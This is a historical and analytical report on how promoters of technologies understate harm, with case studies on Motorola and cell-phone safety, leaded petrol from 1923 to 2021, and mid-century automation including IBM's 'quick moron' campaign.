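# How promoters of new technologies have understated harm, and how to read AI developers' risk statements

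## What strategic understatement is and how it can be shown

Strategic understatement means publicly describing a harm as smaller or less certain than one privately believes it to be, in order to avoid the backlash that candour would bring. That backlash can include public anger, a boycott, regulation, a shutdown or litigation. This report is about promoters of new technologies, meaning the companies, trade bodies, agencies and scientists who have a stake in a technology's adoption and speak for it in public. Critics have brought the charge, with very different amounts of proof, against promoters of leaded petrol, automation, cigarettes, nuclear power and social media. Strategic understatement is now a concern with artificial intelligence too, because the public learns much of what it knows about the risks of AI from the companies that build it.

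Proving the charge is hard, because it concerns what somebody believed and why they chose their words.

### Four conditions

A case counts as strategic understatement if all of these hold:

1. The promoter held information, or a belief, about a harm.
2. The promoter's public statements gave a milder picture of that harm.
3. The gap between the two was deliberate.
4. Fear of the audience's reaction was a reason for it.

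The gap between what promoters believe and what they say can be a matter of degree. Few promoters are certain that their product does harm; more often they think it might. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, notes that a speaker who is uncertain can be more or less insincere. Suppose a company's chief scientist privately puts the chance of a serious harm at 30% and publicly calls it "remote". The scientist has not denied a known fact, but has presented the risk as much lower than their own estimate. If the scientist had said "possible, and we don't know yet", there would be no such gap.

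A company can also understate harm by accident. In a large company, a toxicologist's warning may never reach the press office, and a spokesperson may then reassure the public in good faith. This is bad management and may be negligence, but it isn't strategic, because nobody chose to understate the harm. When someone does choose to, fear only has to be one of their reasons for the understatement to count as strategic.

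Strategic understatement doesn't require lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that the other person will believe it. A true statement meant to mislead is a "palter". In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A good deal of corporate reassurance misleads in the same way, and a search for outright lies would miss it.

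### Neighbouring categories

A hypothetical case shows what counts as strategic understatement and what doesn't. A company sells a new kind of room heater, and a reporter asks the chief executive whether its fumes damage the lungs. "We have no firm evidence that they do," she says.

Suppose a reporter asks an executive at a heater company about fumes, and she answers that there is no firm evidence of harm. If the company's tests found no problem and she thinks the heater is safe, her answer is sincere optimism, even if doctors find damage ten years later. If the tests conflict and the company's chemists honestly cannot agree what they mean, the same answer reports scientific uncertainty. It is strategic understatement if the chemists agree that damage is likely and have told her so, and she chooses the word "firm" because a frank answer would bring in the safety inspectors. If no reporter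 had asked and the company had never said anything about fumes, she would merely be silent. If she answered the reporter and also paid a laboratory to publish studies that make the chemists' conclusion look shaky, she would be manufacturing doubt. Telling a hotel chain that the tests found nothing, in order to close a sale, would be fraud. Telling investors that an ordinary heater is so powerful that governments ought to be frightened of it would be hype.

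American judges have had to draw some of these distinctions in lawsuits by investors. The leading case on sincere optimism is Omnicare, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that an opinion in a company's registration statement does not become an untrue statement of fact just because events prove it wrong. The company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about how it formed it. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*, that a reasonable investor may take an opinion to convey something about its basis. For example, "We believe our heater is safe" suggests that somebody checked. A promoter can therefore sincerely believe a product is safe and still mislead people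 about how much work went into reaching that belief.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors could not sue under the main securities-fraud rule over a "pure omission", where a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning, but could sue over a half-truth. In the Court's example, reproduced by JD Supra, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content near 3%. In 2016 the UN's shipping body capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it announced a fall in contracted storage in 2018, its share price dropped 41%.

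That distinction is sensible for the history of technology as well. Promoters understate a harm when they speak about it but leave out the unfavorable facts. If they have never spoken about it and nobody has asked them, they may be breaking a duty to warn, but they have not understated the harm.

Promoters who understate harm soften their own account of it, while those who manufacture doubt attack a finding that is already well supported, usually through third parties. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compared five industries and organisations to compile a list of tactics for manufacturing doubt, and described groups that deliberately misrepresent "knowable facts". The word "knowable" matters because disputing a single weak study is a normal part of science.

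Fraud overlaps with understatement more than the heater story suggests, since deliberately playing down a product's harm can also defraud people who buy it because of that milder picture. Hype has less in common with understatement. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* includes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, which is speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true, and much hype fits that description. Someone who understates a harm has a view of how serious it is and presents it as milder.

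### Which reaction the promoter feared

People usually act from more than one motive. In January 1993 David Reynard sued the phone maker NEC America, claiming that its mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. The Nation's *How Big Wireless Made Us Think That Cell Phones Are Safe* reports that Reynard went on national television, a congressional subcommittee announced an investigation, and investors began dumping mobile-phone shares. The industry's trade association, CTIA, then mounted a response. It faced a lawsuit, a frightened public, possible regulation and falling share prices at once, and its leaders did not need to decide which of these they were responding to.

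One way to pull the motives apart is to imagine removing one reaction and ask whether the promoter would have spoken differently.

"Fear of backlash" fits fear of public panic best, because there the promoter worries about how people will respond to the words themselves. But this motive often goes with a real belief that the danger is small. In 2000 an official inquiry reported on how Britain had handled BSE, or "mad cow" disease, a cattle disease that proved able to kill people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry concluded that ministers and civil servants had not deliberately lied. They had run a "campaign of reassurances", often without firm grounds, to prevent consumer panic and to protect beef exports. If the officials believed what they were telling people, the fear was real and there was no gap between belief and statement,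 so the case fails the test. (The newspaper's two motives are also quite different ones. Exports are a matter of sales.)

Fear of regulation fits strategic understatement nearly as well, because a promoter who plays down a harm to keep regulators from acting is managing their reaction. If this is the motive, we would expect the promoter to play down the harm to officials as well as to the press.

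Lawsuits fit this account only partly. People sue mainly because they believe a product has injured them, and a company's lawyers worry about candour because it can become evidence. Time's *Silicone Blues* described Dow Corning, then facing hundreds of lawsuits over its silicone breast implants, as "sitting on evidence" and minimising women's complaints. A company in that position has reason to keep quiet even if the wider public is calm.

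Lost sales fit the idea of backlash least well, because a customer who learns of a drawback and buys something else isn't retaliating against anyone. If every lost sale counted as backlash, every advertisement that leaves out a defect would be strategic understatement, and the term would cover most of commerce. Boycotts are the exception, because people who join them refuse to buy in order to punish the seller.

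### What the evidence can prove

Internal documents are the best evidence because people wrote them at the time, for colleagues, and usually without expecting strangers to read them. A good set can establish all four conditions, but internal documents need careful reading, as papers from Motorola show.

In December 1994, Norman Sandler of Motorola's communications department wrote to the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller about a then-unpublished experiment. Henry Lai and Narendra Singh, at the University of Washington, had exposed rats to microwaves for two hours at power levels then considered safe, and found more DNA breaks in their brain cells. *Motorola, Microwaves and DNA Breaks* (Microwave News, 1997) printed one of Sandler's memos and excerpts from a draft strategy paper. An executive vice president wanted a line that "puts a damper on speculation arising from this research".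 The drafters wanted to keep Motorola off camera and were recruiting independent experts "willing and able to reassure the public", and Sandler thought they had "sufficiently war-gamed" the issue.

So Motorola knew of the finding, chose its words for their effect, and had the public's reaction in mind. The papers do not establish that anyone at Motorola believed phones were breaking people's DNA. The line that looks most like a confession, which begins "How can Motorola downplay the significance of the Lai study", is a hostile question that the drafters expected from outsiders and scripted an answer to. Motorola's main scientific objection, that Lai and Singh had not used cellular frequencies, was fair, though Sandler and the executive differed over how prominent to make it. RCR Wireless reported that Sandler later said there was nothing improper about the memo.

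The draft is still open to criticism. According to it, there was "absolutely no basis" for determining whether the researchers had found what they reported, yet the company's own consultant had said publicly that the results, if replicated, could call accepted ideas of safety into question. The draft was only somewhat milder than the consultant's statement, and the quoted wording was only proposed for a standby statement. It was not manufactured doubt either, since one unpublished and unreplicated experiment is not a well-supported finding. But manufactured doubt usually starts with a search for experts who will reach a particular conclusion.

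A larger weakness of documents is that outsiders see so few of them. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, a review of 361 articles published up to 2011, found that 325 (90%) relied on tobacco company papers. Litigation had forced the release of more than 47 million pages of those papers by the time of *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, which still called its findings conservative because the companies had a history of destroying documents. Companies also withhold papers as privileged legal communications, so finding no evidence of understatement in the available files proves little. Those files also do not always contain the expected admission. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* found that scientists at Philip Morris consistently saw addiction as having many causes, with factors other than the drug at least as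 important as nicotine.

Sworn testimony comes next. It is good for establishing who knew what, and when, because a lawyer can ask follow-up questions, which a memo doesn't allow, and a witness who lies risks prison. But witnesses speak years afterwards, with lawyers to prepare them, and they can mislead without committing perjury. A lawyer once asked a businessman named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a large personal Swiss account for over five years. In 1973 the Supreme Court held unanimously that such an answer is not perjury. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* tells prosecutors that a jury considers whether the witness believed the answer was true, not whether the witness meant to mislead.

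A later admission is credible because it goes against the speaker's interests, but the speaker also chooses how much to admit. In 1992 Dow Corning released hundreds of pages about its breast implants. The Los Angeles Times' *Data Raises New Concerns on Breast Implant Safety* reported that, in an accompanying statement, the company said it had known for 20 years that some gel would seep out, but that its officials had not believed the leakage would cause health problems. The admission establishes that the company knew about the leaks, but the company did not concede that it believed they were harmful, which a charge of understatement requires.

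Conduct that contradicts a promoter's public statements is weaker evidence still. If the heater company calls its fumes harmless but quietly fits extractor fans in its own test rooms, somebody there takes the fumes seriously. But that person may still think harm is unlikely. People insure houses that they don't expect to burn down, and a 2% chance of harm can justify a fan. Conduct can reveal a doubt that the promoter never mentioned, but it seldom shows how large the doubt was or why the promoter kept it back.

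A promoter's interest is the weakest evidence of strategic understatement. Every promoter gains from reassuring people, including honest ones with safe products, so the motive alone doesn't show that a particular statement understates harm. It is still a reason to check the statement. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization’s programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) acknowledges evidence that industry-supported studies are less likely to find risks, but this tendency across many studies doesn't show that any particular one is biased.

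### Strategic, and so far true

Thirty years later, the reassurance Motorola wanted to give looks mostly right. Elwood and Karipidis describe a review, commissioned by the World Health Organization, of 63 studies of people. It found no increased risk of brain cancer from mobile phones. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the result, the highest level their grading system allows for studies of this type. In New Zealand, the rate of glioma, a brain cancer, fell slightly between 1995 and 2020 while almost everyone acquired a phone. Karipidis led the cancer review and also sits on the international commission that recommends exposure limits. Critics say this overlap compromises the reviews' independence.

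Animal studies are more contested. Another of the WHO-commissioned reviews reported with high certainty that exposed male rats developed more gliomas and heart tumours, but other scientists have criticised the review's methods. Two newer experiments, in Japan and Korea, exposed rats for over 18 hours a day for two years. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer in rats* (2026) reports no significant change in tumours and no evidence of DNA damage, the harm that had worried Motorola. ARPANSA is the Australian radiation agency where Karipidis works. In Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project*, three critics reply that the experiments were biased towards finding no effect because they used a single exposure level and had too little statistical power. ARPANSA acknowledges that 70 rats per group may be too few to detect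 a small rise in a rare cancer.

None of this bears on what Motorola's staff were doing in 1994, because whether a statement is strategic depends on the speaker's reasons for making it, not on whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner who wants to mislead his interrogators tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The guards find and arrest the comrade in the cemetery, so the prisoner's statement is true even though he was lying.

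In the BSE case, by contrast, the officials had not deliberately lied, but their reassurance was wrong. So whether a disaster follows does not show whether a promoter was candid about the danger. A promoter who would have issued the same reassurance whatever the studies found has given the public no information about the harm, even when the reassurance is correct.

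## Leaded petrol, from the 1920s to its worldwide end in 2021

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in February 1923. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. For decades, the makers of leaded petrol assured the public that it was safe. Unlike the reassurances about mobile phones, these assurances were badly wrong, and the companies' own papers show what some of the people who gave them knew at the time.

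### An additive called Ethyl

The additive was tetraethyl lead, a liquid that stops engine knock. In a petrol engine, a spark lights a mixture of fuel and air, which should then burn smoothly. Knock happens when part of the mixture explodes by itself after the spark. It limits how far an engine can compress the mixture, and so how much power the engine gets from a gallon. *The Early History of Ethyl Gasoline* (Boyd, 1943), an internal General Motors history, reports that Thomas Midgley, an engineer who later worked for the company, had used pressure measurements by 1916 to rule out early ignition, which is how popular histories often describe knock. In December 1921 Midgley's laboratory found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon prevented knock, at a cost of about a cent.

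Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial lead poisoning, had found more than 500 cases in Illinois alone. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history based on company and government archives, describes the warnings that scientists sent to General Motors in 1922. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". That December the Surgeon General asked whether the companies had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had given the question "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

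Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, named its leaded petrol additive "Ethyl". *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes letters between two officials at the U.S. Bureau of Mines, which General Motors was paying to test exhaust fumes on animals. In November 1923 a chemist at the Bureau objected to using the trade name, and remarked that the company was "not particularly desirous of having the name 'lead' appear". His superintendent replied that he was leaving the word out on purpose, in case of leaks to the newspapers, because it was "apt to prejudice somewhat against its use". The letters record the officials' views, not General Motors' own explanation, but they are consistent with the company's advertising, such as a full-page magazine advertisement from 1927 that never mentions lead.

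### What the companies knew by 1924

General Motors had asked the US Bureau of Mines not to issue progress reports, because it expected newspapers to print "scare headlines". General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and in August 1924 the new company asked for the right to approve anything the Bureau published about the product. The Bureau agreed to this condition.

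That same month three doctors, one from each company, finished an internal report as the Tetraethyl Lead Committee (1924). They considered the "extreme toxicity" of the undiluted liquid "already amply established". Four workers had died in violent delirium, and the skin absorbed the liquid almost immediately, even on very brief contact. The doctors were much less sure about the slow build-up of lead in the general public, which they called by far their most difficult problem. They reserved final judgment, but thought the risk unlikely ever to become very serious. They also wanted outsiders, including the Bureau of Mines, to do the experiments, since this would be "much more convincing for the general public".

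Five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died between 26 and 30 October 1924. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Workers had been dying at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey, since September 1923, but those deaths had received little publicity. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the death toll across the three plants at 13 to 15, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

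On 30 October Midgley met the press at Standard Oil's headquarters. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead, dried them on a handkerchief, and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute. He said he would run no risk "doing that every day". Yet at the same event he blamed workers at another plant for ignoring the danger of constantly absorbing the fluid through their hands and arms. About a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. He also knew about the hallucinations by late 1923, when, according to a Standard Oil chemist's memo in the August report, he explained a theory about their cause.

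This case meets all four conditions for strategic understatement of the danger to workers. Midgley knew the liquid was poisoning people and chose to show reporters something much milder. The fear is also well documented. Kettering later recalled that the directors were "in a blue funk" and "very much afraid". New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey soon banned sales.

The evidence that the companies knowingly understated harm is weaker for the danger that exhaust fumes posed to the public. The companies' doctors thought that risk was probably small, and the companies told people roughly the same thing but exaggerated their certainty. In July 1924 Graham Edgar, a research director at General Motors, assured the American Medical Association that the Bureau's tests would show "no danger" of lead poisoning from even prolonged exposure to exhaust. A month later the doctors were still waiting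 for results. Edgar may have been more confident than they were, so it isn't clear that he knowingly understated the risk.

### The 1925 conference and the Ohio study

The Bureau published its findings the day after the fifth Bayway death and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Hamilton and others objected that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and that General Motors had paid for the work. In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and on 20 May the Surgeon General brought more than 100 people to Washington to discuss the additive.

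The companies argued that leaded petrol would conserve oil, that all progress carried some risk, and that careless workers had caused the accidents. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the discovery an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed. Hamilton pointed out that a company might control conditions in a factory, but nobody could control them across the whole country. Henderson and Hamilton both thought the companies should have to prove the product safe before selling it.

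The critics were wrong about some things. Henderson had told newspapers that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by, which was far-fetched because the petrol contained so little of the additive. Most public health officials at the conference thought it unfair to ban the product without proof of harm.

Some experts were less confident in private. Emery Hayhurst, of the Ohio health department, told the conference that 27 months of use should already have revealed any poisonings. Six days earlier, he had written to a government colleague that he could "quite agree" with a doctor who wanted to stop the general public from using lead, but feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl, and had written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that reported "complete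 safety". The journal came close to apologising for the editorial in 1985, according to Rosner (2026), who testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead. Hayhurst's letter shows that his public statements differed from his private beliefs, but the reason he gave was human progress, not fear of backlash.

After the conference the Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven medical and scientific experts, who had about seven months to report. They studied 252 men in Ohio:

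| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning among those who used or handled leaded petrol. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. But none of the men studied had used leaded petrol for more than about two years, and the committee warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character". It urged Congress to pay for further research, but the government never carried it out, and Ethyl resumed sales.

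### Where historians disagree

Historians agree that the companies knew the concentrated liquid was dangerous, but disagree about whether the companies also lied about the alternatives. Kettering and Howard said at the conference that there was no practical substitute for lead. Kovarik argues that they knew this was false. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock, and four months after the conference Howard privately described benzene blends as "equal or superior" to Ethyl petrol.

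Rosner and Markowitz had earlier accepted that tetraethyl lead made the modern car possible. They wrote before 1991, when General Motors' institute opened Midgley's files. Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* describes these files as almost the first company papers available to the public. Boyd's internal history partly supports each view. Wartime tests had shown that alcohol and benzene blends allowed higher compression, but both had drawbacks in aircraft because benzene froze at about 40°F and alcohol held too little energy per pound. So substitutes existed, though the companies had reasons besides profit to find fault with them.

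Historians also disagree about the scientific evidence available in 1925. Rosner and Markowitz call it ambiguous. Kovarik thinks the companies misled the committee with an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. He thinks Edgar, the chemist responsible, must have known that lead would collect there only at first.

### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe, a young physician from Cincinnati, had represented General Motors on the doctors' committee of 1924. At the conference he promised that if anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public, Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion.

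Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on work by Alan Loeb to explain why Kehoe's demand for data, which sounds like ordinary scientific caution, favoured Ethyl. The public carried the risk whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. If it was harmful, Ethyl could go on selling it for the many years that proof would take, and if it was harmless, Ethyl had been right to sell it.

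The rule also depended on somebody looking for the harm, and for about 40 years hardly anyone outside the industry did. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice to leave further studies to the companies. The lead industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid nearly all of his salary, and he was also Ethyl's medical director. In 1943, Randolph Byers found behaviour problems in 20 children with lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research money, then threatened to sue when he refused it.

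Kehoe taught that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can get rid of it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He set the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). His evidence was fundamentally flawed because the people he treated as unexposed had been exposed to lead. One group worked in the Dayton plant, though not directly with tetraethyl lead. Another lived in a Mexican village and ate from dishes that contained lead. Kehoe found lead in their bodies and concluded that it was normal.

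### Patterson, Needleman and the phase-out

While Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, was measuring the age of the Earth, stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He built an unusually clean laboratory, which let him measure how much lead was there naturally. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, and wrote that the average resident was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe had shown only that a certain amount of lead was typical, and Patterson argued that this didn't make it natural or safe.

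Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but advised the journal to print the paper so that others could demolish it. In June 1966 both men testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that traffic policemen, garage workers or motorists were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. When Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed that lead below the poisoning threshold was harmless, Kehoe doubted that many "would be as certain as I am". Patterson told the senators that there was no such threshold, because the body responds to lead by degrees.

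Kehoe's private review suggests that he believed his own testimony. In it he concluded that the human body could apparently adapt to the lead that industry had added to the environment. This is very close to what he said in public, so the second condition, a public picture milder than the private belief, isn't met. But he told Muskie that the air in Cincinnati now held less lead without mentioning that the earlier samples had come more often from industrial sites, and that omission counts against him.

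The companies' conduct in the 1960s looks more like manufactured doubt than strategic understatement. According to Needleman, people from Ethyl offered Patterson research money in the hope of more favourable results, and he later lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. But pressure on a critic doesn't show that Ethyl's managers privately thought he was right. The case for strategic understatement is therefore stronger for 1924 than for the 1960s, although leaded petrol was exposing far more people by then.

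Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, then looked for harm in children who seemed healthy. In the 1970s he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth keep a longer record of exposure than blood does. After allowing for social background and other factors, they found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and in 1991 a misconduct inquiry began after a law firm that represented Ethyl suggested it. Both ended in his favour.

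The phase-out began mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, favoured these devices for meeting the pollution limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also proposed limits on health grounds in 1972, but according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support them publicly. Ethyl sued and won in 1974. In 1976 the full appeals court reversed that decision and held that, contrary to Kehoe's rule, the agency could act as a precaution without proof of actual harm.

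Average blood lead in American children under six was 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s. By 1996, the year the United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles, the average was 3.6. Blood lead fell similarly in other countries that removed lead from petrol, so a purely American cause is unlikely.

Lead-related heart disease killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out, according to a 1985 EPA estimate cited by Type Investigations (2000). A 2022 review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, puts premature deaths worldwide in the millions, in addition to widespread damage to children's intelligence and attention.

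### Ethyl's and Kehoe's credibility

Ethyl's credibility suffered at first. Reporters at Midgley's press conference were openly sceptical, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years. But people later forgot the dispute. Kovarik reports that when Ethyl went to court in 1974, none of the lawyers knew there had been a public fight over leaded petrol in the 1920s.

Kehoe kept his standing for about 40 years and led several professional societies. Needleman dates the loss of Kehoe's influence to the late 1960s, after Patterson's measurements. The loss was gradual, and the National Academy of Sciences still made him a consultant to its study of airborne lead in the early 1970s. The additive maker Octel was still using his argument in the 1990s, when its newspaper advertisements in New Zealand called lead "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar, and salt", according to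 *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*.

Ethyl also sold MMT, a manganese additive that reduces knock. Inhaling a lot of manganese can damage the nervous system, and opponents of MMT cited the company's record on lead as a reason for suspicion, though that record was not evidence about manganese. Ethyl replied that nobody had shown harm at the levels cars would produce. In 1994 the EPA refused to allow MMT in unleaded petrol because it could not rule out a risk to health. A federal appeals court overturned the refusal in 1995, ruling that the law let the agency consider only the effect on emission controls. Canada banned imports of MMT in 1997, and Ethyl claimed US$251 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The next year Canada lifted the ban, paid Ethyl about US$13 million, and said that current science did not show MMT to be harmful.

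## Automation and the computer, from the 1930s to the 1960s

A whole town knows when its mill lays people off, so companies that sold or installed labour-saving machinery could not hope that the job losses would go largely unnoticed, as Ethyl's directors could with deaths inside a chemical plant. The companies and their critics argued about whether people who lost work in one place would find it in another, which was harder to see.

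### Technological unemployment

"Technological unemployment" occurs when machines replace workers faster than the economy creates new jobs for them. The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase in 1930, and by 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Many Americans blamed machines for at least part of this, as the historian of technology Amy Sue Bix describes in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000). Companies, engineers and scientists responded with years of publicity, including exhibits at the 1933 and 1939 world's fairs, and insisted that machines create more jobs than they destroy.

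Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT, argued in a 1938 essay, "The Bogey of Technological Unemployment", that for industry as a whole technological unemployment "is a myth". His reason was that inventions start new industries and cut prices until many more people can afford the product. He conceded that it could be "a very serious social problem" in a town whose mill had shut, or in a craft that a new technique had replaced.

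Compton had a stake in the matter, since MIT trained the engineers who designed the machines. But his essay included both the concession and the reassurance, so readers could see which harm he was discounting, and nothing in it suggests that he privately expected worse. Wartime employment soon supported his view. By 1944 unemployment had almost vanished, although American factories had more machinery than ever, so the unemployment of the 1930s was probably due more to a lack of spending than to machines.

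### The 1955 hearings

By the 1950s the worry had a new name, "automation", which was too recent to be in the standard dictionaries. People used it for everything from mechanical arms that passed parts between machines to electronic computers. The most distinctive new element was feedback, in which sensors check the work and send the result back to an earlier stage, where the machine corrects for a worn tool without an operator.

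In October 1955 a congressional subcommittee under Wright Patman of Texas held nine days of hearings on automation, the first in Congress on the subject. Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, was the most alarmed witness. Time's *AUTOMATION* reported his example of an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once required 117. Reuther expected electronic controls to run "entire plants, offices or departments" one day, and he warned that without planning the country would drift into mass unemployment.

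His figures cover a single production line. They don't show how many more engines the company sold as a result, or whether the other 76 workers lost their jobs or moved to different ones. Reuther also had a stake in the issue, because alarm about automation helped a demand he was making. A contemporary article on the Marxists Internet Archive reports that he wanted a guaranteed annual wage to support workers through the first period after a machine displaced them.

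The industry witnesses included General Electric president Ralph Cordiner, a vice president of Ford, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers. The subcommittee summarised their evidence in *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955). Most of these witnesses thought consumers would want so many new and better products that the 40-hour week would hardly shrink in the near future, and some even foresaw a shortage of workers. The union witnesses were more inclined to expect a much shorter week, but no witness on either side opposed automation.

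The subcommittee accepted much of the industry's argument. Automatic processes had made some products possible, such as polyethylene and colour television tubes, which require more precision than people can achieve by hand. Members were especially impressed by the jobs a product created outside the factory. Every town needed television repairmen, even if the factory that made the sets might employ few people.

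They also recognized that the newest industries would almost inevitably be highly automated, so it would be unwise to assume that these industries could absorb everyone whom older ones let go. The losses also fell on particular people and places. A middle-aged worker could find a lifetime's skill obsolete overnight. Witnesses told the subcommittee that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, a smaller car-making city. The railways' switch to diesel locomotives partly caused persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania.

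The subcommittee wanted companies to treat retraining and displacement as part of the cost of a new machine. It proposed no broad economic legislation and relied mainly on general prosperity to create other jobs. It also complained that some people developing labour-saving machines were "still apparently unaware" of their effect on the economy. If that was so, those people had overlooked a harm rather than understated it.

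Benjamin Fairless, who had run U.S. Steel, was much blunter than the subcommittee. He called the fears about automation "vicious propaganda" and a "miserable fraud". Time quoted his calculation that a 1955 car, built at 1955 wages with the tools of 1908, would cost well over $65,000. He asked how many jobs there would be in Detroit at that price.

This is a good argument about total employment, but it does nothing for the 76 workers on Reuther's engine line. The accusation of fraud was also unfair, because some of the alarming figures came from industry. Another article on the Marxists Internet Archive cites a Ford spokesman for a 25–30% cut in direct labour, and the trade magazine *Mill and Factory* for Buick engine lines that did all their machining without production workers. The article is partisan, but manufacturers had good reason to publicise such figures, since saving labour was a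 major reason to buy the machines.

So industry told engineers and buyers how many workers a machine replaced, and told the public that there would be plenty of work. Both statements could be true, since one was about a production line and the other about the whole economy. Someone who heard only the second would still get a more optimistic account than the buyers did. But nothing in the subcommittee's findings suggests that Cordiner or the other industrialists privately expected mass unemployment, and the simplest explanation of what they told Congress is that they were sincerely optimistic.

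Some promoters thought the problem was the vocabulary. In a speech from the period, published by the free-market foundation FEE, the speaker complained that "automation" had become "a menacing word", and cited a poll of more than a thousand factory workers, who said they favoured "new and improved machines".

### IBM and the "quick moron"

The same worry led IBM to avoid the word "computer", according to John McCarthy, the mathematician who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and worked with the company in the late 1950s. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled that IBM switched to "data processing machines", perhaps as early as 1955, because the phrase would frighten customers less. The practice was probably older. IBM had launched the 701, its first commercial scientific computer, as an "Electronic Data Processing Machine" in 1952, several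 years before the company's programs for playing games and proving theorems attracted attention.

Those programs came from a group under Nathaniel Rochester, one of the 701's designers. Arthur Samuel wrote a program that played checkers, Alex Bernstein wrote one that played chess, and Herbert Gelernter wrote one that proved theorems in geometry. The best-known account of what happened next is in Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, which NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI* quotes at length. Officially, IBM let Bernstein use an expensive machine for chess because success would show its business customers that computers could solve problems as hard as theirs.

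According to McCorduck, IBM's stockholders asked its president, Thomas Watson Jr., why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives began to fear that such impressive programs would make the machines seem "so psychologically threatening that customers would refuse to buy them". They decided on a hard-sell campaign that pictured the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". The campaign drew on a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace that a machine can do only what people tell it to do.

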